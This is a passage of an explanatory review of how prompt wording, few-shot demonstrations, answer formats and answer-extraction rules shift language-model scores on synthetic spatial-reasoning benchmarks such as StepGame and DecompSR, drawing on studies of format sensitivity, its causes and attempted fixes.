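# How prompt wording and few-shot examples change language-model scores on synthetic reasoning benchmarks

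## What is a synthetic reasoning benchmark, and what does an evaluator choose in the prompt?

A synthetic reasoning benchmark is a test of how well language models reason, with questions and correct answers that a computer program generates from rules and sentence patterns. A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a typical question, the prompt briefly describes where several objects are, and the model must work out where one is relative to another. The model's score is the share of questions it gets right.

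That share depends on the model's ability and on the evaluator's choices: the wording of the instructions, the solved examples before the question, the required answer format, and the rule for reading the answer.

### How a program writes a question and its answer

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of twenty small question-answering tasks. Its generator simulates a world, like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. Commands such as "joe go playground" and "joe get football" change the state of this world, and the program turns each command into an English sentence, using synonyms ("grabbed", "took") for variety. The program gets the answer to a question such as where the football is from the simulation, so nobody has to read the story to write the answer key. Answers are single words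 or short lists, so they can be marked right or wrong. Tasks 17 and 19 cover relative position and route finding. Task 15 tests simple logical deduction. Given "Sheep are afraid of wolves" and "Gertrude is a sheep", the model must deduce what Gertrude is afraid of.

bAbI's spatial stories need only one or two steps of reasoning. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022), in *StepGame*, made the number of steps adjustable. For a chosen number k, their program draws k + 1 objects from a pool of 26 and links them in a chain, giving each neighbouring pair one of eight directions at random. It then picks two objects from the chain for the question. Finally it puts every link into English, using sentence patterns that crowdworkers wrote after looking at pictures (23 patterns for left and right, 27 for above and below, 26 for the diagonals), shuffles the sentences, and works out the answer from the chain.

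The hop count, also written k, is the number of stated relations that a solver must chain to answer a question. StepGame also uses k for the number of links in a story, but a question may need fewer links because the program picks the two queried objects at random. For example, a story with ten links may hold a question that needs only three. McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) prevented this mismatch in *DecompSR*. Their program takes a random walk of k steps on a grid without revisiting any point, which guarantees that a k-hop question needs k hops. They also ran a logic solver over the finished sentences to confirm the answers.

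*SPARTQA* (Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2021) uses richer scenes, made up of blocks that contain many coloured shapes. A grammar describes each scene in a story of about nine sentences, and a program computes the answers to four types of question by applying spatial rules. The benchmark also includes a smaller set of stories and questions written by two students.

The resulting stories are dull and rather stilted. Researchers accept this partly because the program that placed the objects has a record of exactly where they are, so the answer key avoids the mistakes people make when they label questions by hand. But the English can still misdescribe the layout. If a sentence pattern has "left" where it should have "right", the key is wrong for that question. *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Hogg and Cohn, 2024) found this fault in 14 of StepGame's 214 patterns.

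The researcher also controls the difficulty. McPheat and colleagues generate stories of up to 100 hops. They can shuffle the sentences, add irrelevant ones, or replace the objects' labels with people's names or invented words, all without changing the underlying layout. The researcher then knows what caused a change in score, which is hard to arrange with questions from school exams or the web.

Then there is the supply of fresh questions. Language models learn from enormous collections of web text, and a published test may be among them, answers included. With a generator, a researcher can write new questions after the model has finished training. Shi and colleagues count 10,400 possible questions at k = 1 and more than 23 million at k = 2, before counting the different wordings. (At k = 1 that is not many. StepGame's own test set has 10,000 questions for each k, so one-hop freshness has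 to come mostly from the wording.)

### A two-hop question worked through

Take this story and question:

> A is above B. B is to the left of C. What is the relation of A to C?

No sentence mentions A and C together, so the solver must chain two relations (k = 2). The easiest method is to give every direction an offset on a grid: left is (−1, 0), right is (1, 0), above is (0, 1), below is (0, −1), and each diagonal is the sum of two of these. If C is at (0, 0), then B is at (−1, 0) because it is to the left of C. A is above B, so A is at (−1, 0) + (0, 1) = (−1, 1). A is therefore to the upper-left of C, and the answer is upper-left.

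The answer depends only on the signs of the two coordinates. If A were at (−4, 1), the answer would still be upper-left. If one coordinate is zero, the answer is left, right, above or below.

If the horizontal and vertical offsets are both zero, the two objects share a point. For example, "A is above B. B is below C" puts A where C is. StepGame's chains can double back in this way, so it allows a ninth answer, "overlap". DecompSR's walks never revisit a point, so eight answers are enough.

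The number of allowed answers fixes the guess rate, which is the accuracy expected from choosing an allowed answer at random. It is 1/8, or 0.125, for eight answers and 1/9, or about 0.111, for nine. On long stories, a guesser can do better without any reasoning. If the program draws its directions evenly, two objects many hops apart seldom end up in the same row or column, so most of the correct answers are diagonals. Guessing at random among only the four diagonals will then score closer to 0.25.

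### A complete prompt and its parts

The model receives more than the story and the question. The right-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is a complete prompt for the two-hop question. It follows the general structure of the DecompSR prompts but uses simpler words.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | Read the story about where some objects lie. Work out how the first object in the question lies relative to the second. |
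| List of allowed answers | Choose one of these: left, right, above, below, upper-left, lower-left, upper-right, lower-right. |
| Answer-format request | Finish with a line that contains "Answer:" and your choice, and nothing else. |
| Demonstration 1 | Story: G is above H. Question: What is the relation of H to G? Answer: below |
| Demonstration 2 | Story: D is to the right of E. F is below D. Question: What is the relation of F to E? Answer: lower-right |
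| Question | Story: A is above B. B is to the left of C. Question: What is the relation of A to C? |

Every row involves a choice, such as whether to call the directions north and west, put the format request at the end, or drop the word "Story". McPheat and colleagues present each demonstration as an earlier turn of the same conversation, with the solved answer as the model's reply, while Li and colleagues put theirs one after another in a single text.

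The word "template" has two meanings in this field, which causes some confusion. A prompt template is the fixed text an evaluator wraps around every question: instructions, labels, layout and answer request. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines it as a function with one or more slots that becomes a prompt when the slots are filled. Rewording it changes how the evaluator asks the question. A problem template is a sentence pattern with slots that the benchmark uses to generate the questions themselves, such as "{X} is above {Y}" or "{Y} has {X} directly over it". Rewording this kind changes the wording of the story the model has to understand, but not where the objects are.

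An evaluator can write many prompt templates with the same meaning. The prompt spread is the difference between a model's best and worst scores over a set of such prompts. If a new wording raised every model's score by four points, the ranking of the models would not change. The part of the effect that differs from model to model, called the model-by-prompt interaction, does not cancel when all the models share a prompt, so it can change the ranking.

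### Demonstrations and written reasoning

A demonstration is a solved example that stands in the prompt before the question. Prompting without any is zero-shot, and prompting with a small number is few-shot; the prompt in the table is two-shot. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) gives the general form, which for m demonstrations comes to

prompt = I + T(x₁, y₁) + … + T(xₘ, yₘ) + Q(x)

I is the instruction (the first three rows of the table), T formats an example question with its answer, Q formats the question under test, and the plus signs join the text. When m = 0, the prompt contains only I and Q. Its length grows linearly with m, the number of demonstrations.

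Besides the number of demonstrations, an evaluator chooses which ones to use, their order and their difficulty. McPheat and colleagues use five demonstrations, with hop counts of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Li and colleagues tried that same mix, a set of ten with one demonstration for each hop count from 1 to 10, and a set of five that all match the question's hop count.

The demonstrations in the table go straight from question to answer, but an evaluator may also want a chain of thought, which is written intermediate reasoning before the final answer. The evaluator can ask for it in the instruction, which works zero-shot, or write it into the demonstrations for the model to imitate. Li and colleagues wrote it into their demonstrations for StepGame. Each worked answer starts from one of the queried objects and repeats three steps until it reaches the other: find a sentence that mentions the current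 object, restate the relation in plain words, and add the offset.

Such requests are partly redundant for reasoning models, whose training leads them to produce a long reasoning trace before answering, without being asked. McPheat and colleagues count a model as a reasoning model only if it outputs a trace or its provider reports that it used more than zero reasoning tokens. By that test, the same model counts as an ordinary one when the evaluator switches its reasoning off, so the label depends on the model's settings as well as the model.

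### Settings outside the text

An evaluator can add a system message, which comes before the user's prompt and gives general instructions for the whole conversation. If only one of two evaluators adds one, they can be running different tests even when they send the same user prompt to the same model. The prompts that McPheat and colleagues print contain no system message.

Temperature controls how random the output is. For each possible next token, the model computes a raw score z, and the software then draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. In the limit as T approaches 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for their chain-of-thought runs. McPheat and colleagues used each provider's default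 and typically ran every question three times, because no setting they had tried, including 0, made the answers fully repeatable.

The output-length limit is the largest number of tokens the model may produce. A model that reasons at length can hit the limit before it reaches its answer line, and the evaluator will then usually mark the question wrong. Anthropic's interface required a limit, and McPheat and colleagues set it to 512 tokens.

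Answer extraction uses a rule or a judge to turn a model's output into an answer that can be marked. The rule is often a regular expression, a search pattern that looks for something like "Answer:" and takes the text after it. Suppose four models reply to the two-hop question with "Answer: upper-left", "Answer: Upper left.", "A is above and to the left of C" and "northwest". All four give the correct direction. A strict rule credits only the first, a looser one also accepts the second, and a human reader or another language model acting as judge would probably accept all four. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop a popular evaluation library, warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that without the extraction code or the raw outputs, it is difficult to tell whether a model failed at the task or at the format.

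Some evaluators make the answer easier to extract by adding a closing phrase after the model's reasoning, so that the next few tokens should be the answer. *A Hopfieldian View-based Interpretation for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) lists such phrases for several tasks, for example "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is".

### Two ways of scoring an answer

So far the model has written a reply and the evaluator has read it. This is scoring by generated text. The other method, scoring by the probability of each option, does away with the reply. The evaluator attaches each allowed answer to the prompt in turn and has the model compute how probable that continuation is. For an answer a with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, after a prompt x,

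log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. The evaluator doesn't have to extract an answer from the model's output, so even a model that never learned to follow format requests gets a usable score.

Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by another number below one, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Suppose the wrong answer, "left", is a single token with probability 0.30, and the right answer, "upper-left", splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The product for "upper-left" is 0.288, so "left" scores slightly higher. If the evaluator divides the logarithm of each option's probability by its number of tokens, the scores become −1.20 for "left" and −0.41 for "upper-left", and the right answer scores higher. Biderman and colleagues describe this correction and two others.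 One divides by the option's length in bytes, which does not depend on how a given model splits words. The other subtracts the log-probability the option has without the question, which removes the advantage of words that are common anyway.

The evaluator must also decide whether and how to show the answer options. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three layouts. In the cloze layout, the prompt holds only the question, and the model scores each full answer without seeing the alternatives. In the multiple-choice layout, the prompt lists the answers beside letters, and the model scores the letters. In the hybrid layout, the prompt lists the answers without letters, and the model scores their full text. The prompt in the table would be a hybrid if the evaluator had the model score the full text of each answer. To make it multiple-choice,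 the evaluator would have to rename the objects, because "A" would otherwise be both an object in the story and an answer label.

The scoring method depends largely on the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), option probabilities are more common for models still in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they only learn to continue text. For models later trained to answer questions, evaluators normally check the generated answer for an exact match. Access also matters, because many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which tests models on multiple-choice mathematics questions, scored models with public weights by option probability and closed models by generated text, so a difference in scores between the two groups may reflect the scoring method as well as ability.

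Evaluators who use chain-of-thought prompting usually score the generated text rather than the probabilities of the answer options. Option scoring reads those probabilities directly after the prompt, but the model must write its reasoning before that reasoning can affect the answer.

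## How far can new wording or layout of the instructions move a score?

How far a score moves depends mostly on the model. For many open models released between 2023 and 2024, scores on a task typically differ by 7 to 19 points between the best and worst layouts of the same prompt. For larger and later models, the gap is usually below 5 points. Nearly all of this evidence comes from non-synthetic tasks, so it applies to synthetic benchmarks only by analogy.

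### A search for the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of formatting choices that should not matter. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar joins fields with spacing such as a new line or two vertical bars. For multiple-choice questions, it also labels the options with letters, digits or Roman numerals.

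Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors and differ only in capitalization, separators, spacing or option labels. "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but not to "Text: … Answer: …". The demonstrations and their order stay fixed, as does the wording of the instruction except for references to the option labels, so this tests layout rather than wording.

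The 53 tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. Nineteen are multiple-choice and 34 are classification, mostly of ordinary text. In one task, the model must decide whether a short passage concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model calls per task, so Sclar and colleagues used a search that gives most of the questions to promising formats. The search keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy. In every round, it draws one value at random from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on 20 new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Half of the calls go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 51,200 calls, the search came within 1 point of the true spread between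 the best and worst formats, while dividing the calls evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

With only ten random formats per task, the median spread in scores was 7.5 points across models and numbers of demonstrations. Later papers tend to quote the largest spread instead, 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B.

Some of the large gaps came from tiny edits. On the stereotype task, a prompt with "passage:" and "answer:" got 4.3% right, and the same prompt without the two colons got 82.6%. Guessing among the four categories would score about 25%, so the 4.3% suggests that the colons pushed the model towards the same wrong answer regardless of the passage.

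### Why a maximum overstates one arbitrary choice

An evaluator who picks a prompt without much thought is in effect using one format chosen at random. The spread is the difference between the best and worst formats tested, so it grows as the researcher tries more formats, even if format affects the model no more than before. Suppose formats shift a model's accuracy by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two random formats then differ by 2.3 points on average, the best and worst of ten by about 6, and the best and worst of 320 by nearly 12.

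The same growth appears in the real data. Going from 10 to 20 formats raised the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The 76-point figure also involves a second selection, because it belongs to the worst task for one of several models. (It isn't even the largest in the paper. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a spread of 87.6 points on one task.)

Sclar and colleagues also changed one element at a time, which is closer to the evaluator's situation. When they scored by option probability, 11% of these changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more, compared with 24% when they checked the generated text against the correct answer. Most small edits made little difference, but it was hard to predict which ones would matter. If a first edit raised accuracy, a second was no more likely than chance to raise it further.

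The range grows even faster when a study picks the best and worst prompt separately for each question. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems from three non-synthetic benchmarks about 20 times each and tested eight open models. On average, the share of problems a model got right under at least one wording was 74.7 points higher than the share it got right under every wording. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 38.2% when a problem counted only if the model got it right under every wording.

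A model that got each of 21 wordings right with an independent probability of 0.95 would pass all of them only 34% of the time, even though its accuracy on any single wording would still be 95%. The 74.7 points therefore measure something quite different from the prompt spread, which compares whole-benchmark scores. The rewordings also changed the problems rather than the instructions around them.

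### Varying several features at once

Evaluators choose wording and layout together. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, varied five features jointly: 13 phrasings of the instruction, 6 kinds of option label, 7 separators between options, 6 orders of the options, and zero or five demonstrations, for a total of 6,552 prompts per question. They ran Llama, OLMo and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, collecting about 250 million outputs. The questions come from non-synthetic multiple-choice benchmarks on school subjects, common sense and reading.

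Mistral's average score varied by up to 8 points across the 13 phrasings, with each average taken over all the other features. This is the study's cleanest measure of the effect of wording alone.

The most dramatic result is for the OLMo model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, where accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. But one of the six option orders puts the correct answer first in every question. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% under that order and zero under one that always puts the correct answer elsewhere. Some of the range probably reflects this kind of preference for certain positions, which evaluators would normally avoid measuring by shuffling the options. Each score is also based on only 100 questions, so it has a standard error of up to 5 points, and some of that noise affects the highest and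 lowest scores.

Five demonstrations narrowed the range in most datasets, but it often stayed above 20 points. The benchmark's original prompt also often favored Mistral. In 35 of 57 subjects, the model's score with that prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts.

### What larger and newer models show

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated the format test on eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used ten formats and two fixed demonstrations on 52 tasks chosen by Sclar and colleagues' criteria. Most of the tasks are not synthetic, but a few come close, such as deciding whether a given word is the longest in a sentence or counting the words that contain a given letter. People wrote the sentences for these tasks, though a program could compute the answers.

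They then ran GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks, with two of the small models for comparison. The table shows these results alongside the 320-format runs from 2023. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because a search over 320 formats finds more extreme cases.

| Model | Source | Tasks | Formats | Typical spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | Sclar and colleagues | 53 | 320 | 17.1 (median) |
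| GPT-3.5 | Sclar and colleagues | 53 | 320 | 6.4 (median) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Seleznyov and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 16.1 (mean) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Seleznyov and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 19.0 (mean) |
| DeepSeek V3 | Seleznyov and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 4.5 (mean) |
| GPT-4.1 | Seleznyov and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 3.2 (mean) |

On single tasks, the spread in scores for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points. For all eight small models, format mattered more when the model generated its answer than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that some of the reported sensitivity comes from the rule used to extract answers from the model's output.

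Most results for 2026 models are side findings of studies about something else. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), average accuracy over 15 tasks varied by 2.6 points for Gemma-4-31B and 3.7 points for Qwen-3.6-27B across five ways of marking off segments of the context. Gains on one task can offset losses on another in these averages.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) attributes roughly 0.1% or less of the variance in individual answers to the prompt on four non-synthetic benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. This share understates the prompt's effect on scores, because most of the variance in individual answers comes from differences in question difficulty. If a model averages 92%, 0.1% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 1 point between prompts.

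Synthetic tasks also provide some evidence. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) uses randomly drawn cases of an electrical grid calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 37% or 38% of its answers within 5% of the true value under all four prompt formats. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best format in a first set of 50 cases was no longer the best in a new set of 100, so its initial advantage may have been sampling noise. In Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues' *CombEval* (2026), which generates counting problems and solves them exactly, GPT-5.5 was steadier than less capable models when surface wording changed, though these changes were to the problem templates, not the prompt template.

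Nobody has found a layout that is best everywhere. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares prompt wrappers padded to nearly equal length, so that longer prompts have little advantage. A layout with explicit delimiters came first most often, but in only 12 of 28 combinations of model and task. Some choices seem not to matter. In a check reported in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), the choice of commas, semicolons or vertical bars to separate list items made no notable difference.

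The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the answer makes models less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction, a task far from a reasoning benchmark. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 more consistent across reworded instructions, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen3 model less consistent. Larger models tended to be more sensitive to rewording than smaller ones.

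### Why equivalent prompts give different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the fact that a model is a mathematical function. Each layer turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the later layers turn that into probabilities for the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function near h₀ by a straight line, so the change in the log-probability of the correct answer is roughly

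Δ log P ≈ g · Δh

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which log P changes as h₀ moves in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this product is at most the length of g times the length of Δh:

|Δ log P| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Liu and Chu found that language models move equivalent prompts apart as they process them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts, Δh, grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose. If a model mapped equivalent prompts to nearly the same point, Δh would be close to zero and the answers would have to agree. Image classifiers do something similar in their middle layers, where they gather pictures of the same class together.

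The account predicts that edits hurt performance more when they move the hidden state further. In most comparisons, typing errors moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Within a model family, models with a higher bound also tended to be more sensitive by an existing measure, though there were only two or three models per family.

Liu and Chu also copied the hidden state from one prompt into the model's run on the other and let the remaining layers finish. When they did this three quarters of the way through Qwen1.5-4B on ARC, a set of school science questions, the average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 0.73. In terms of probability, the gap shrank from a factor of about 12 to a factor of about 2.

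This is weaker support than it looks. Replacing the state late in the computation leaves few layers in which the two runs can diverge, so the gap should shrink under almost any theory. The bound limits how far the answers can differ, but a high limit does not mean they will differ. It also relies on a straight-line approximation, and such approximations are least reliable when the two points are far apart, which is what Liu and Chu found. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters, and none of the five datasets is a synthetic reasoning benchmark.

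Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look instead at how the words of a question work together. They take the log-odds of the correct answer as the model's output score, v, and measure it again with some of the words masked. For two words such as "green hand" (an idiom for a beginner), the interaction is

I = v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

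With invented scores of 3.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, it is 2.1, which is the part of the score that appears only when both words are present. The same alternating sum works for larger groups of words, and all the interactions together add up exactly to the model's original score. (They would do so for any function, so the exact fit is no evidence that the model reasons in this way.)

Qin and colleagues computed these interactions for 50 open models under five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. When two templates led to different answers, about half of the important interactions changed sign. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. A model can therefore answer correctly under both templates even though the words affect its answer quite differently in each.

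Instruction tuning, larger model size, demonstrations, and a dense architecture (one that uses every parameter in every computation) were associated with lower sensitivity. All four mainly stabilized interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words, which were the least stable to begin with, hardly improved.

If this carries over to synthetic stories, a question that requires combining ten sentences should be more fragile than one that requires combining two. Qin and colleagues used ARC, MMLU and a set of open-ended instructions, so they did not test this. The finding about size also has exceptions, since the robot-scoring results above showed the opposite.

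A simpler explanation is that models handle familiar formats better than unfamiliar ones. If so, models should score higher with formats that were common in their training data, models with different training data should do best with different formats, and training on many formats should reduce the spread in scores. Qin and colleagues suggest something similar for instruction-tuned models, which have seen many examples of a template wrapped around a question. Mistral's good results with the original benchmark prompts would also fit, because those prompts circulate widely. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies counted how often each format occurs in a model's training data and compared that with the model's score. The third prediction has been properly tested, and the simple version of it did poorly.

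### Attempts to make models less sensitive

Seleznyov and colleagues trained each of their eight models on the same examples in several formats, using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread in accuracy across formats fell significantly in only one model. It did not change significantly in six, and in the remaining one it was smaller before training. Training on more formats evidently helped the models learn the tasks but not to ignore the layout.

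Batch calibration, the most successful of the five methods they compared, needs no training. It averages the log-probability of each answer option over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the option's score. If a layout makes the model favour "Yes" regardless of the question, the subtraction removes that advantage. Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all of them. This suggests that a good part of the layout effect is a general bias towards certain answers, like the one the two colons seem to have caused.

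But the method assumes that correct answers are fairly evenly distributed. When 90% of the answers belonged to one class, its performance fell more than that of any other method. Long StepGame stories could cause the same problem, since most of their correct answers are diagonals.

Another method, template ensembling, averages the option probabilities over five formats. It reduced the spread in four models but also lowered accuracy, because one bad format can drag down the average. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers instead took a majority vote over the answers, which does not require access to probabilities. The mean spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises answers whose probability changes when random tokens replace part of the input. On average, it ranked below ordinary few-shot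 prompting in prediction quality. The last of the five methods adds a penalty to LoRA training when the model's outputs differ between two formats. It had a higher spread and lower accuracy than LoRA training without the penalty.

The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) offers a reason why training on many phrasings works so poorly. Each training example produces a gradient that determines how much to raise or lower every weight. For 57% of the weights, at least one phrasing of an example would raise the weight while another phrasing of the same example would lower it. Ordinary training averages the gradients, and about a fifth of their total magnitude cancels out.

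To address this, Sadrieh finds the majority direction for each weight and averages only the updates that agree with it. If three phrasings produce updates of +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.3 and this method gives +2.5. One version first discards the smallest updates, and the other discards updates at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

This nearly halved the variance of the results on individual examples in models whose weights were all trained, with little loss of accuracy. The tests covered four models from two families and used ordinary language tasks, not synthetic ones. Other training methods raised accuracy more but did not reliably reduce the variance. One of them adds a training objective that pulls the hidden states of equivalent prompts together, which should work if Liu and Chu are right about the cause. Sadrieh found that it grouped the states by answer label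 rather than by prompt, so its failure does not show whether Liu and Chu are right.

Halving the variance on individual examples may not halve the prompt spread. Two prompts can both score 70% while disagreeing on a fifth of the questions, if each leads to the right answer on half of them. In Sadrieh's data, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from interactions between prompt and example, where a phrasing that helps on one question hurts on another. Much of that variability averages out in a benchmark score, so reducing it can make a model much more consistent for users with little change in the prompt spread.

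## How much of the change comes from the answer format and the way answers are read?

The answer format and the way answers are read often account for most of the change when the evaluator marks small or older models with a rigid rule. A better way of reading the replies can shrink a difference of tens of points between prompts to a point or two. But many open models actually reason somewhat worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON, while several newer closed models are barely affected. Most of the evidence again comes from non-synthetic tasks, but a few of the tests below are synthetic.

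### Three ways to lose the same mark

Suppose a story places a lake west of a village. The question asks where the lake is relative to the village, and the answer key has "west".

If the correct answer is "west" and the model replies "The lake is to the west", a rule that compares the whole reply with "west" will mark it wrong, even though the model reasoned correctly.

If the evaluator requires a one-word answer, the model can't write out the chain of relations. On a long story, this may make its reasoning worse and lead it to answer "east" when that is wrong, and any grader should reject that answer.

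If the format leaves too little room for long reasoning, the model may also hit the output-length limit before it finishes its answer, stopping at "The lake is to the".

All these cases get the same score. A better extraction rule would get "The lake is to the west" marked correct, but not "east", and only a higher length limit would help the unfinished reply. The evaluator also needs a rule for scoring replies that aren't on the list of answers, such as the "cannot be determined" that OpenAI's o1 gave to some spatial questions.

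### When the marker misses a correct answer

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, marked answers to GSM8K's arithmetic problems in two ways. A regular expression looked for "The final answer is" followed by digits, and a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each reply and picked out the answer. GPT-3.5 scored 43.7% with the regular expression and 75.5% with the model. Gemma 2 9B gained much less, going from 82.5% to 86.0%, and Llama 3 8B dropped from third of the six models to fifth. The rule was the same for every model, but it missed far more answers from some than from others. (Extraction faults on GSM8K have also lowered zero-shot scores in particular.)

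A few regular expressions can recognise more correct answers than a language model does. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt re-marked some of the replies that Tam and colleagues had saved from Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, a synthetic task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The score was 35% with a strict regular expression, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku reading the answers, and 61% with a handful of looser expressions. The strict expression had rejected "The final answer is: YOOI" because of the colon. Kurt wrote the looser expressions after reading the failures, so they would probably do slightly worse on new replies.

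### Does a model judge make prompt sensitivity disappear?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from rigid marking. They tested four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three closed models on six non-synthetic benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each reply matched the correct answer, given the question, the correct answer and the reply.

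The biggest contrast is for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which can't be right. Twelve scores that span 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

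Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
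| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The two middle columns give the fair comparison, because the last column adds closed models for the first three benchmarks. Most of the closed models score well above the open ones, which makes them easy to rank. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the four open models still changed rank considerably when the judge scored the answers.

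These three benchmarks are multiple-choice, and their "rigid" method was option probability, not text matching. Switching to the judge therefore changed the task as well as the marking, because the model now had to write a reply. Gemma's lowest score, 25%, is what random guessing would score with four options. Several templates asked for a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]", which makes a bare letter an unlikely next token, so the option probabilities may not have shown which answer the model favoured. By contrast, Sclar and colleagues and Seleznyov and colleagues found option probabilities less sensitive to format than generated text. Their prompts contained demonstrations, which showed the model what form the answer should take.

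MATH is a better test of marking alone. The rigid method extracted the final expression from each reply and used algebra software to check whether it equalled the correct one. Using the judge instead made almost no difference to scores, so a carefully written rule is evidently enough. Spatial questions need a much simpler rule, since they have only eight or nine possible answers. It has to accept "to the west" and "West." without matching the "west" in "northwest".

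Hua and colleagues also had three students mark the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, under all 12 templates, with one model per benchmark. All 12 replies got the same verdict for 73% of the questions, while the template affected whether the model was right for the other 27% (48% on GPQA). Many of these changes cancel out in the average score, as in Sadrieh's data, so the study shows that scores move less than earlier work suggested, even though some individual answers still change between right and wrong.

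The judge makes mistakes too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with the students was about 0.98 or higher on the multiple-choice benchmarks, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which asks open questions about stories. The students agreed with one another only slightly better on NarrativeQA (0.69). A judge can also add variation to the scores. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own replies on ARC-Challenge, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

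A judge may also misread spatial answers. If the question asks where the lake is and the expected answer is "west", the judge may reject "The village is to the east", although it states the same fact. If the question asked where the village is, the judge might match "The lake is west of the village" to "west", although the right answer would be "east". None of the six benchmarks focuses on spatial relations, so the agreement figures don't measure how often such errors would happen.

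### Accuracy range and parseability range

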